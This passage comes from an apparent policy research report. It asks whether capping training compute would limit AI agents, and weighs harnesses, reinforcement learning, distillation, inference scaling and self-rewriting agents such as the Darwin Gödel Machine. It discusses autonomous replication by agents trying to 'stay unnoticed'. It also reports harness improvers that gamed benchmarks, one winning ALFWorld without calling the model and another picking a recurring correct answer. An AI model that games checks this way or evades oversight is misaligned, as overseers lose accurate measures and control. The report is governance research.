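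These results suggest that switching from one competent harness to another would add about zero to five points on ordinary coding tasks. Gains of 10 to 30 points are plausible if the first harness is generic, badly connected or short of context. Anyone judging a capped model needs to know which of these situations a safety test resembles. A specialised harness for replication might improve on a generic one by more than the coding comparisons suggest, because developers have already spent years refining harnesses for coding.

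### Do weaker models gain more?

A cap would keep developers from building models as strong as they otherwise could, so if harnesses help weaker models most, it would provide less protection than a comparison of the models alone implies. By a common rule of thumb, pre-training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token of text, so a limit of 10^24 FLOP would let a developer train a model with 27 billion weights on about 6 trillion tokens. The small open-weight models in these experiments are probably a better guide to capped models than Claude Opus 5.5 is.

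Weaker models seem to gain more from a better harness on software repair. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared leaderboard results for mini-SWE-agent with those for fuller harnesses. Replacing mini-SWE-agent with OpenHands raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 52.8% to 66.4%, a gain of 13.6 points, but raised the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet's score by only 5.5 points, from 64.9%. The stronger model had less room to improve, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because the ratio of successes to failures also rose more for the weaker model, by 77% compared with 28%.

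Hu and colleagues then ran ten open-weight models themselves on 300 SWE-bench Pro tasks. For the Qwen family, OpenCode's advantage over mini-SWE-agent shrank from 6 points with the weakest model to 2.7 with the strongest. In the DeepSeek family, the weakest model gained little, the middle ones gained more, and the strongest gained 0.6 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model has to reach some threshold before it can use a complex harness well, and that a sufficiently strong model no longer needs one for this kind of task.

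*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks. Models with higher average scores tended to vary less between harnesses (rank correlation −0.76). Nine models scored 5 to 9.5 points higher in their best harness than in their worst. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, partly because it had trouble with Goose's tools. Such a mismatch is a reason to distrust a small model's low score from a single harness.

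The pattern weakens or reverses on harder and more open-ended work. Hu and colleagues also used ProgramBench, where the agent writes a program from scratch to match the behaviour of an existing one. Only the newest and strongest models consistently benefited from OpenCode on this benchmark. Across the full set of 200 tasks, replacing mini-SWE-agent with Claude Code added 9.5 points for the strongest Qwen model and 7.6 for the strongest DeepSeek model.

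*Harness-Zero* (2026) reports a similar reversal for a harness in which a second copy of the model reviews every step before the agent takes it. Compared with a fixed harness optimised by a program, this review raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 1 point and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 4. It lowered the score of the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 1 point and that of the weakest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, by 12.

Starace predicted, before running the GAIA tests, that stronger models would depend less on the harness. This held on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Claude Opus 4.7. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, with no steady decline. Donahue's leaderboard pairs don't show a smaller effect for stronger models either, though they have the selection problems described above.

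One explanation fits most of these results, though none of the experiments tests it directly. Some harnesses supply a routine, such as finding the right file, running the tests and trying again, which helps a model that can do each step but can't organise them. Strong models have often learned the routine for software repair in training, so they gain little. Other harnesses depend on the model to plan, delegate or review its own work, and those help only if its plans and reviews are good enough to act on. The smallest models are the least studied, and *Mingbird* (2026) points out that earlier harness studies had left out models with 2 to 4 billion weights.

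If the threshold is real, a small increase in training compute could raise a model's ability quite sharply, which is a problem for a cap. A model slightly above the threshold might gain a lot from a good harness, but tests of one just below it would give little warning because it would look harmless in every harness. The evidence for the threshold is still thin, since it rests mainly on a few models from two families.

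### From benchmarks to replication

Coding benchmarks resemble the technical parts of replication, such as getting software to run on a new machine, but they usually supply everything the agent needs, and a program checks the work. They don't measure how an agent would deal with a bank or a hosting company. The comparisons also include few of the most relevant technical tasks. Only two of Vats and Golev's 50 tasks involved configuring a system or service, and both models failed them in every harness.

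Tests outside coding come somewhat closer. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models in five harnesses on 156 cases under a bank's conduct rules. An agent that breaks such a rule may get no error message, just as an agent managing an account may not learn what it did wrong. Averaged over the models, the harnesses scored between 87.3% and 92.1%, and the best one added a reviewer. One Qwen model got 82.1% of cases right when it could reach the rules only by searching for them, and 93.6% with the reviewer. Another model showed no significant effect. This is some evidence that checking in advance can prevent errors that nobody would report to the agent, but no real bank responded to the agents' actions.

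Average scores can also hide whether an agent finishes the whole job, which is what matters for replication. In Yao and colleagues' general tasks, about half the attempts earned at least 80% of the credit, but only 26% completed everything. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score changed little between harnesses, while the share of tasks it fully completed varied by nine percentage points. Most benchmarks also don't distinguish harmless failures from harmful ones. Kapoor and colleagues found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card, which could earn the same zero as giving up.

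Even the small gaps may matter over a long run, because gains in reliability compound. A test of 445 tasks would probably miss a true improvement in success rate from 80% to 84%, but that improvement would raise an agent's chance of completing ten independent jobs in a row from 11% to 17%.

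## How much can fine-tuning and more computation per task add?

On tasks where a program can check the answer, further training and longer reasoning have together added about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, and sometimes far more. They have added much less on tasks that mainly test knowledge. A developer does the further training once and every copy of the model benefits, but each copy needs extra compute to reason for longer on every task.

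### The 2023 estimates

The usual measure of these gains is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to raise the score as much. Davidson and colleagues introduced it in a survey that relied on published results rather than new experiments. They mostly looked for a small improved model that beat a larger unimproved one. For example, Toolformer, an early tool-using model with 6.7 billion weights, beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times more compute to train, so the gain was at least 20. Where no such pair existed, they interpolated. In one case, a better way of training a verifier raised a maths score by 8 points, while a model with about 200 times the pre-training compute scored 20 points higher. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the gain is 200^(8/20),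 or about 8.

Most of the methods improved performance about as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, and their one-time training typically used less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text used the most, about 10%.

These figures are out of date, because the models are from 2020 to 2023 and developers have since built most of the methods into ordinary training. The models are still relevant in size, though, because GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Toolformer's base model took 1.5 × 10^22, both below a cap of 10^24.

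### Why the gains vary and do not multiply

Toolformer had a gain above 20 in arithmetic and above 7 in question answering, but none in translation, even though it had a translation tool. InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, had a gain above 3,900 when people judged how well it followed instructions, which is what OpenAI had trained it to do. It had no gain on many standard language tests.

A huge gain can also mean that extra training compute barely helps on that test. By the logarithmic method, fine-tuning plus a majority vote over many answers equalled the effect of 1.2 million times more training compute on competition mathematics, a figure Davidson and colleagues found hard to believe. Expressing gains as training compute is also meaningless where a bare model can't attempt the task at all, which is true of most of replication.

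Two improvements that fix the same mistakes add little more together than one does alone. On school maths problems, the same fine-tuning had a gain of about 5, and adding the majority vote raised it only to about 6 while using more than 16 times as much computation at inference. When DeepMind added six improvements in turn to its programming system AlphaCode, three of them slightly lowered the success rate. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns in general but had too little data to measure them.

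The gain also depends on model size, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats it as a function of training compute instead of a fixed number. In the 2023 survey, larger models often gained more, so a figure measured on a small model may understate the gain for a model trained up to the cap.

### What newer estimates add

The most useful recent estimate concerns reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fitted a curve of benchmark score against pre-training compute for OpenAI's models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match its reasoning successors. On a set of graduate-level science questions, matching o1 would have taken about 9 times GPT-4o's compute. Across benchmarks, the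 estimated multiples ranged from 1 to 100, centred on 10, although the reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than GPT-4o. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no gain.

Estimates differ on how much of this gain came from training and how much from longer reasoning. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, and credited training and longer reasoning with about half each. For the same pair of models, Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* attributes most of the gain to reasoning for about 30 times longer. Part of the disagreement is about what to count as training. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times more text than its predecessor, so some of the gain Epoch AI attributed to training came from extra inference. The split matters for a cap that counts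 only training FLOP.

Some much larger figures are yearly rates of improvement across new models, not gains for an existing one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a median fall of about tenfold a year in the training compute needed for a fixed capability, with individual cases ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold, and describes its method as quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates an even faster rate.

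### Further training on open-weight models

The best-documented recent case is Composer 2, a programming model from Cursor, the company behind an AI code editor. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor continued pre-training the model on mostly code, then applied reinforcement learning on programming tasks inside its own harness. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for both models in that harness.

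| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5, as Moonshot reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (Cursor's own programming tasks) | 36.0 | 61.3 | none |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 47.3 | 61.7 | 50.8 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (software repairs) | 65.1 | 73.7 | 73.0 |

The improvement is smaller against Moonshot's own figures, in the last column, at 11 points on the command-line tasks and almost nothing on the repairs. Composer 2 had trained in Cursor's harness and Kimi K2.5 had not, so part of the gap between them comes from a poor fit between Kimi K2.5 and the harness. The largest gain, 25 points, is on CursorBench, whose tasks are most like those Cursor trained for.

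Cursor published no FLOP total. Microsoft Azure's catalogue entry *FW Kimi K2.5* reports that Moonshot started from an earlier model and pre-trained Kimi K2.5 on about 15 trillion more tokens. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token, so at six FLOP per weight per token, this stage alone took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Aman Sanger of Cursor described the company's reinforcement learning as "a 4x scale-up" without giving a baseline. If he meant four times the compute of the base model, Kimi K2.5, Cursor's run was around 10^25 FLOP. If he meant four times an earlier run, the total can't be estimated this way because no figure for that run is public.

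The older runs fall on both sides of 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, two thresholds that matter in the debate over limiting further training. These FLOP counts come from, or follow from, estimates by Davidson and colleagues.

| Run | Further training, FLOP | Compared with 10^22 | Compared with 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | 1 × 10^19 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| InstructGPT | 1 × 10^21 | 10% | 1% |
| Orca (taught by a larger model) | 2 × 10^21 | 20% | 2% |
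| Minerva, largest version (cleaned scientific text) | 2.5 × 10^23 | 25 times | 2.5 times |

Composer 2 very probably belongs at the bottom of this table, since 10^23 FLOP is about 3% of what Kimi K2.5's last stage of pre-training took. A limit at either threshold would therefore have stopped Cursor but allowed teaching a model to use tools or follow instructions.

Smaller runs could still be useful. With a model like Kimi K2.5, 10^22 FLOP is enough to train on about 50 billion tokens, or half a million agent runs of 100,000 tokens each, not counting the compute needed to generate them. Epoch AI uses a formula that calculates chip time by dividing the FLOP by the chip's peak speed and by the share of that speed the run achieves, which it assumes is 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. On Nvidia H800 chips, 10^22 FLOP would take 14,000 to 56,000 chip-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that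 would cost roughly $28,000 to $112,000, and 10^23 FLOP would cost ten times as much.

Sixteen such chips, about the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored, would need five weeks to five months for 10^22 FLOP of reinforcement learning and one to four years for 10^23. (MIRI's figure of 730 days for 10^24 FLOP implies chips running at their full peak speed, which real training never reaches.) A patient group could therefore do the smaller run without being monitored, but the larger one would be slow.

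### How large reinforcement learning has become

Heim and Koessler's estimate that fine-tuning takes about 1% of pre-training compute no longer holds for leading developers. Ord's illustrative figures for reinforcement learning, as a share of pre-training compute, are about 1% for OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, and 10% for its successor o3. xAI's launch chart for Grok 4, in July 2025, showed reinforcement learning using about as much compute as pre-training. Ord thought in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that level but were probably not far off.

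Some models may have used less pre-training compute than their predecessors. Epoch AI says GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI chose to scale up post-training on a smaller model. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, January 2026) credits major capability gains to more compute for reinforcement learning. According to the agency Digital Applied, Cursor's Composer 1.5 used more compute after pre-training than its base model used in pre-training. A cap that counted only pre-training would miss about half or more of the compute used to train such models.

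The returns are poor, however. Ord found that OpenAI's models needed about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to go from 20% to 80% on a competition maths test, or 15 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, raising the limit from 10^22 to 10^23 would add about 15 points on a test where the model scores in the middle range.

Digital Applied reports that Composer 1.5 used 20 times more reinforcement learning than Composer 1 on the same base model. By Ord's slope, that should have added about 20 points, but Cursor's scores rose by 6 to 9. Scores may rise more slowly with extra reinforcement learning on programming tasks than on maths problems, and the 20-fold figure comes from a vendor's blog.

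Returns are poor partly because the model learns little from each run. If an agent writes a million tokens and then gets a pass or a fail, the run yields at most one bit of information. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that such training extracts about a millionth as much information per FLOP as pre-training does. This would be a serious obstacle to training an agent directly on a task as long as replication. To address the problem in Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor inserted a short hint at the step where a run had gone wrong and trained the model towards the hinted behaviour, so that it could learn from one bad tool call among hundreds of good ones.

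Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi K2.5 weights as Composer 2, and Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a substantial improvement after training on 25 times more synthetic tasks. So at least two rounds of further training improved the same base model. Even so, Cursor is training its next model from scratch, with ten times the total compute.

### Does it add new abilities or only reliability?

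If reinforcement learning only makes a model do reliably what it could already do sometimes, many attempts by the model without that training would achieve the same, and reinforcement learning would not fix the failures that persist across retries.

In the cleanest experiment, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), small models were trained on human chess games and then given reinforcement learning on puzzles with known solutions. Reinforcement learning steadily raised the share of puzzles solved in one attempt. But when each model had 16 attempts, the larger models gained almost nothing from it, and further pre-training often helped more. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning made moves that were already likely even more likely. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that the model had almost never chosen,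 but it also made wrong moves more likely.

Cursor got a different result with Composer 2, where the average score and the best-of-several score rose together. Its models are about a thousand times larger than the largest chess model and its tasks are far more varied, so both results may be right. The cautious choice when setting a cap is to assume Cursor's result holds, because it comes from the kind of model people use as an agent.

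Shen and colleagues' chess experiments also tested how to divide a fixed compute budget, using 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning. For the smallest model they compared, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. The quality of the pre-trained model predicted the result after reinforcement learning, and better pre-trained models also improved faster. Cursor found the same link in a 30-billion-weight Qwen model. This is mildly good news for a cap, because a weak pre-trained model makes everything done afterwards less productive. However, the chess budgets were below 10^20 FLOP, and nobody has published a similar comparison near 10^24.

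### What a given amount of pre-training allows

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked how good a model anyone had made from a base with a given amount of pre-training. They collected scores for about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026, many of them fine-tuned by different people from the same few bases. At each level of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models beat, then fitted an S-shaped curve to those estimates. They tested the curve by fitting it to models from one period and checking it against models from the next.

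| Benchmark | Best score to expect at 10^24 FLOP | Did the curve hold for later models? |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% | Mostly |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 70% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 56% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 (competition maths) | 54% | No, scores kept rising |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 54% | Yes |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 42% | Yes |

On four of the six tests, two years of better post-training barely changed the performance models reached with a given amount of pre-training. On the knowledge test, raw pre-trained models were already close to the curve. Post-training made a large difference only in maths and in following instructions.

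The maths figure was out of date almost immediately, and a regulator who had relied on the early curve would have been badly wrong. In a separate analysis by model size, the same team estimated that the best models with 13 billion weights went from 3% to 94% on the maths test over the period, and from 15% to 52% on the knowledge test. However, small models can still take a lot of compute to train. Training 13 billion weights on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP, and the team saw little improvement in maths among models with the least pre-training compute.

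The study has other weaknesses as a basis for a cap. None of its tests involves an agent. It counts only pre-training compute, so it doesn't distinguish a model trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning from one trained with none. A safety limit also has to hold for the best model anyone makes, but the curve is designed to leave the top 2% above it. The technical part of replication probably resembles maths, the one test where the curve failed, because installing software and keeping it running also gives clear signals of success.

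### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Microsoft's Orca, one of the cases in the 2023 survey, had 13 billion weights and was trained on six million answers with detailed explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It roughly matched ChatGPT across a broad range of tests. Davidson and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT had taken about ten times as much compute to train, so the gain was about 10.

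Training Orca took about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, including fine-tuning. Training GPT-4, whose answers Orca imitated, took around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 250 times as much. Orca's total leaves out all of GPT-4's training compute, which is misleading, but including all of it would be wrong too, because a student model acquires only part of its teacher's capabilities, mostly in the areas the examples cover. Compute can be hard to attribute even within one company. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek partly distilled its V3 model from a reasoning model built on the older V2.5.

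Distillation needs a teacher that is better than the student, so it can't improve the most capable model in existence. But under a cap, a new model trained with 10^24 FLOP could use it to gain some of the ability of older models trained with far more. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.5 can keep it as a teacher. Closed models are easier to withdraw, but any answers people had already collected from them could still be used as training data.

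Even when the teacher model is still available, a student model is useful mainly because it is cheaper to run and fits on more modest hardware. Both would help an agent that has to cover its own costs.

The old teacher's ability doesn't strictly limit the student's, either. A developer can sample many answers, keep only those that pass a check, and train the student on a selection better than the teacher's usual work. In one programming experiment in the 2023 survey, a small model solved 7.5% of problems before training, 21.5% after learning from a larger model's unchecked solutions, and 38.2% after learning only from those that ran correctly. Generating the answers takes little compute. A model with 32 billion active weights would need roughly 4 × 10^20 FLOP of inference to write six billion tokens, about as many as Orca learned from. That is well under a thousandth of a 10^24 cap.

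### More computation per task

The remaining way to add computation is to use more of it each time the model performs a task. The model can produce one long chain of reasoning, or make many attempts in parallel, from which one is chosen.

Ord found a fairly regular pattern in OpenAI's and Anthropic's reasoning models: using a hundred times more inference compute raises a score from about 20% to about 80%, or about 30 points per tenfold increase and 9 points per doubling. In *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) derive the same logarithmic relationship between accuracy and compute by modelling reasoning as a partly random search through learned skills. Each further point therefore takes more additional compute than the last.

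Ord combines two earlier estimates, which together imply that 1,000 times more inference compute matches 100 times more training compute. The equivalent increase in training compute is therefore the inference multiple raised to the power 2/3. The gains in the 2023 survey allow a rough check of this relationship.

| Method | Extra inference | Measured gain | Gain the rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
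| Reasoning step by step | 10 times | over 9 | 5 |
| LATS, an agent that searches among possible actions | 80 times | over 10 | 19 |
| Choosing the best of 100 maths solutions | 200 times | over 26 | 34 |
| AlphaCode with a million attempts instead of a thousand | 1,000 times | over 100 | 100 |

The agreement is closer than we should expect from such crude data. All the measured gains are lower limits, and Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning in later models. But the rule seems good enough for rough estimates on problems whose answers someone can check.

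The trend doesn't hold at either end of the scale. Above 80%, the curve bends and more compute adds less. Some combinations of model and test level off well before that, which is what persistent failures would produce. Inference and reinforcement learning also can't substitute for each other indefinitely. By Ord's figures, ten times more reinforcement learning is equivalent to about three times more inference, and matching a hundredfold increase in pre-training would take a million times more reinforcement learning.

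Under the rule, a model capped at 10^24 FLOP of training could match one trained with 10^26 on suitable tasks by using about 1,000 times more inference on each. A state or a large company could afford that for a few important problems. An agent supporting itself would have to pay for it from its own income. A step that would otherwise cost ten cents of computing would cost $100, and each copy of the agent would have the same expense.

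## Do gains after training keep accumulating?

AI systems have raised the score of a single unchanged model by 15 to 50 points within hours or weeks, nearly always starting from a crude harness. The longest controlled record of ordinary development covers less than seven months and shows no reliable gain. Both periods are too short to show what years of deliberate work on one model would add.

Gains accumulate if later improvements add to earlier ones, and they compound if each improvement also makes the next one easier to find. Compounding would worry a regulator much more, but there is far less evidence for it.

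### Why improvements could pile up

Changes to a harness last longer than most other improvements to an agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, orders the methods by how long their effects last. A revised answer disappears when the run ends, and a small weight update made during use lasts for a session. Changes to the harness, its skill files and its stored notes stay until somebody removes them.

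They also spread easily, because many harnesses are open source. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) counted the releases of five open-source coding harnesses between March 2025 and February 2026. OpenCode averaged 18 releases a week, OpenAI's Codex 12.4, Google's Gemini CLI 10.3 and Alibaba's Qwen Code 10. Microsoft's VS Code, a widely used editor, averaged 0.8. Anyone who runs an old open-weight model can download the newest versions of these harnesses, as well as published skill files.

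The search for improvements can itself produce something reusable. In *Turbo Harness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) condensed the records of one finished search into a playbook, then trained a separate model to use it to adjust the harness for each new task. This beat earlier methods on seven benchmarks. The model doing the tasks stayed the same, but the model adjusting the harness needed training.

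Agents can also benefit from changes in the world around them. If a hosting company adds an API, every agent gains a more reliable way to rent a server, including agents built on old models. Benchmarks are designed to keep the outside world fixed, so they miss these gains.

### One model in 35 releases of the same harness

Ben Sghaier and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether ordinary harness development helps a fixed model. They tested Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight model, in 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a harness designed for the Qwen family. The model attempted the same 50 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified twice in each release, for 3,500 runs in all.

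Later releases solved slightly more tasks overall, but the trend was weak and could be due to chance (rank correlation 0.21, p = 0.23). The model solved 30.5% of the tasks on average, and its best result, 39%, came from one of the earliest releases. Token use per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest, because the instructions grew longer and the model took more turns.

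Version 0.1.5 came out one day after 0.1.4 and used 52% more tokens to solve the same 26% of tasks. Version 0.3.0 more than doubled token use, and the share of tasks solved rose from 26% to 33%. The code changes behind these jumps had passed all of the project's automatic checks, none of which measured how well the agent worked. The developers were adding features, such as support for more languages and output formats, without testing each release on a benchmark, which probably explains much of the flat line.

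The experiment could have missed a real gain. Each attempt had only ten minutes, which penalises a harness that works longer and more carefully, and 50 tasks are too few to detect a rise of two or three points. But a large, steady improvement over the 35 releases would still have shown up.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests every change, which the Qwen Code developers did not do. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite would help. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a benchmark score.

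They started with a deliberately simple coding agent. Its model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights never changed, and it had two tools, a command line and an editor that could only show or overwrite whole files. Each round then went as follows:

1. A fixed program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score raises an agent's chance of selection, and having many working descendants lowers it, but every agent with room to improve keeps some chance.
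2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a programmer.
3. The parent carries out the request by editing its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 software repairs. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents go on to a total of 200.
5. The program adds every agent that can still edit code to the archive, even one that scores worse than its parent.

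After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The winning changes were ordinary engineering: an editor that could view and replace selected lines, a check that rejected empty or useless answers and triggered another attempt, and a step that made several attempts and had a model pick the best. Only about half of the new agents could still edit code.

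The 30-point gain let the machine catch up with existing practice but not pass it. OpenHands, a human-built harness, solved 51% of the same 200 tasks with the same model. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the machine's score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only to 30.7% on the full set.

The test of whether the gains compounded was a variant in which the original simple agent did all the editing. It reached 39%, compared with 50% when improved agents edited themselves, which suggests that a better coding agent is also better at improving coding agents. However, the variant's run cost less, at about $10,000, and each version ran only once on SWE-bench, so some of the 11-point gap may come from extra spending or luck.

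People still wrote the rules for choosing parents and keeping agents. A later system, Hyperagents, makes the improvement procedure itself editable, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a task.

### Benchmarks of AI-driven harness improvement

By 2026, researchers were measuring harness improvement as a skill. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked nine AI models to improve the harness of the same fixed model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each started from a minimal loop with a command line and had at most 48 hours and 20 rounds. The improvers could see results on 160 practice tasks, and their final scores came from 448 different tasks.

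| Tasks | Starting harness | Best AI-made harness | Human-built harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search and hard questions | 11.7 | 46.5 | 46.7 |
| Office work | 38.4 | 41.7 | 43.9 |
| General agent tasks | 48.4 | 59.4 | 56.3 |
| Overall | 29.7 | 46.3 | 47.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the best overall result, closing more than nine-tenths of the gap to the human-built harnesses. Most of the gain came from search tasks, where the starting harness had no web search tool and the improvers wrote one. The improvers found few improvements for office work, which needs procedures specific to each kind of document. The gains are larger than they would be on a random set of tasks, because Huang and colleagues kept only tasks that had responded to better harnesses in earlier trials.

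Most improvers stopped before using all 20 of their rounds because they proposed invalid code or kept repeating themselves, and some made a good harness worse in later rounds. But when Huang and colleagues gave two of the improvers 24, 36 and 48 hours, each increase raised the final score, so the possible gains had not run out after two days.

The gain also depends on which model rewrites the harness. With the same fixed model, the overall gain ranged from 6.2 points when Gemma-4-31B did the rewriting to 16.6 with GPT-5.6 Sol. An old model could therefore keep gaining for as long as better models are available to work on its harness. A model can also improve its own harness. GLM-5.2 raised the score from 38.0 to 48.4 by rewriting the harness for a copy of itself. *Self-Harness* (2026) likewise reports gains on unseen tasks in all nine combinations of model and benchmark it tested, with no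 stronger model involved.

The rewriting can be cheap. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max gained 12 to 14 points for under $40, while GPT-5.6 Sol cost over $500 per run. These figures exclude the cost of running the fixed model on the practice tasks after every change, which made up much of the Darwin Gödel Machine's total cost.

Better harness search methods keep adding small gains. *HarnessFlow* (2026), which explores a branching tree of possible harnesses, gained 10.9 points on average over its starting harness across six benchmarks, and 4 points over Meta-Harness, an earlier method.

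### Overfitting and extra attempts

An improver can raise a score without making the agent better at anything else. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method and found a significant gain in 21. They removed the tricks that worked only on the benchmark being tested and measured how far the score fell. They also gave the original harness as much inference compute as the new one used. On average, at least 54% of the gain came from benchmark-specific tricks and 14% from extra compute.

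The most extreme case is ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. For a model with only 0.8 billion weights, the improver wrote 503 lines of code that won every practice game without calling the model. On LiveMath, a set of research-level multiple-choice questions, three search methods independently found that one recurring answer, "a stronger result can be proven", was correct every time it appeared, so the new harnesses simply chose it.

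Ding and colleagues tried the new harnesses on fresh tasks. Excluding ALFWorld, the gain was smaller than on the practice tasks in 13 of 15 cases and less than half as large in 8. In 4 cases the new harness did worse than the original. Gains on software repair carried over better, since most of them came from neither tricks nor compute, but two of the models that improved on the practice repairs did worse with the new harness on fresh ones. Claude Opus 4.8, working on its own harness, gained nothing on software repair.

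Retrying a task can work as well as rewriting the harness, or better. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave both approaches the same budget of five rounds on 89 command-line tasks. Without tests to check the answers, the starting harness scored 68.2%, five attempts with the model choosing the best scored 72.3%, and the rewritten harness scored 67.4%. GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7% when it had only its own judgement to guide the rewriting. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) found no significant difference at an equal budget, with 65.7% for the rewritten harness on ALFWorld and 64.2% for the original.

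Equal-budget tests are somewhat unfair to harness work, because a developer can build a better harness once and reuse it on many tasks, whereas extra attempts have to be run again for every task. That advantage depends on the harness working on new tasks, and Wang and colleagues found limited evidence that it did. Long games were the exception. On ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, rewriting the harness separately for each game beat repeated attempts with the original by 80%, and on another set of games by 11%. These games give constant feedback, and the agent has to learn things that no model could have memorised.

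The GPT-5.4 result may be the most relevant for an agent working without people. Every method that reliably produced gains had an automatic grader, and *HarnessFlow* lists one as a requirement for its use. An agent installing software gets something close to automatic grading, but an agent trying to keep an account open or stay unnoticed does not.

### Fitting a harness to a smaller model

Specialisation that counts as overfitting on a benchmark can be useful in a job that hardly varies. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven business tasks, such as checking attendance records and approving budget requests. Google's large Gemini 3.1 Pro analysed the failures of a small open-weight model and rewrote its harness, with a budget of $20 for each search for a better one. Yang and colleagues then tested the result on 60% of the cases, none of which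 the search had used. The table shows some results for Gemma 4 26B, the best of the three small models.

| Task | Gemma, general harness | Gemma, adapted harness | Gemini 3.1 Pro, general harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget approval | 75.0% | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| Finding anomalies in sensor data | 5.0% | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| Restructuring code | 32.2% | 65.0% | 86.1% |
| Managing a shopping site | 1.1% | 45.6% | 76.7% |
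| Average of all seven | 31.4% | 80.2% | 89.7% |

The adapted small model cost 7 cents per case, against $1.74 for the large one. On budget approval, for example, the gain came from a harness that gave the model a step-by-step plan, removed tools it didn't need, and blocked it from sending the same message twice.

This result matters for a cap because a model like Gemma 4 26B would probably fit under one. It uses only about 4 billion of its weights for each token, so by the rule of six FLOP per weight per token, 10^24 FLOP would be enough to pre-train it on roughly 40 trillion tokens. On a routine job, a capped model in a tailored harness may perform as well as a much larger model in an ordinary one. But the larger model wrote the tailored harness, so some of its ability passed into the harness, much as a teacher model's ability passes to a student in distillation.

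Adapted harnesses helped less as the work became more varied. When Yang and colleagues increased the number of different workflows within a task, average accuracy with them fell from 89.1% to 68.0%. Weak models also gained less. For example, Ministral 3 8B rose only from 9.5% to 25.0% and still solved nothing on two of the seven tasks. Replication combines many kinds of work, so a single tailored harness would help less with all of it than with its repetitive parts.

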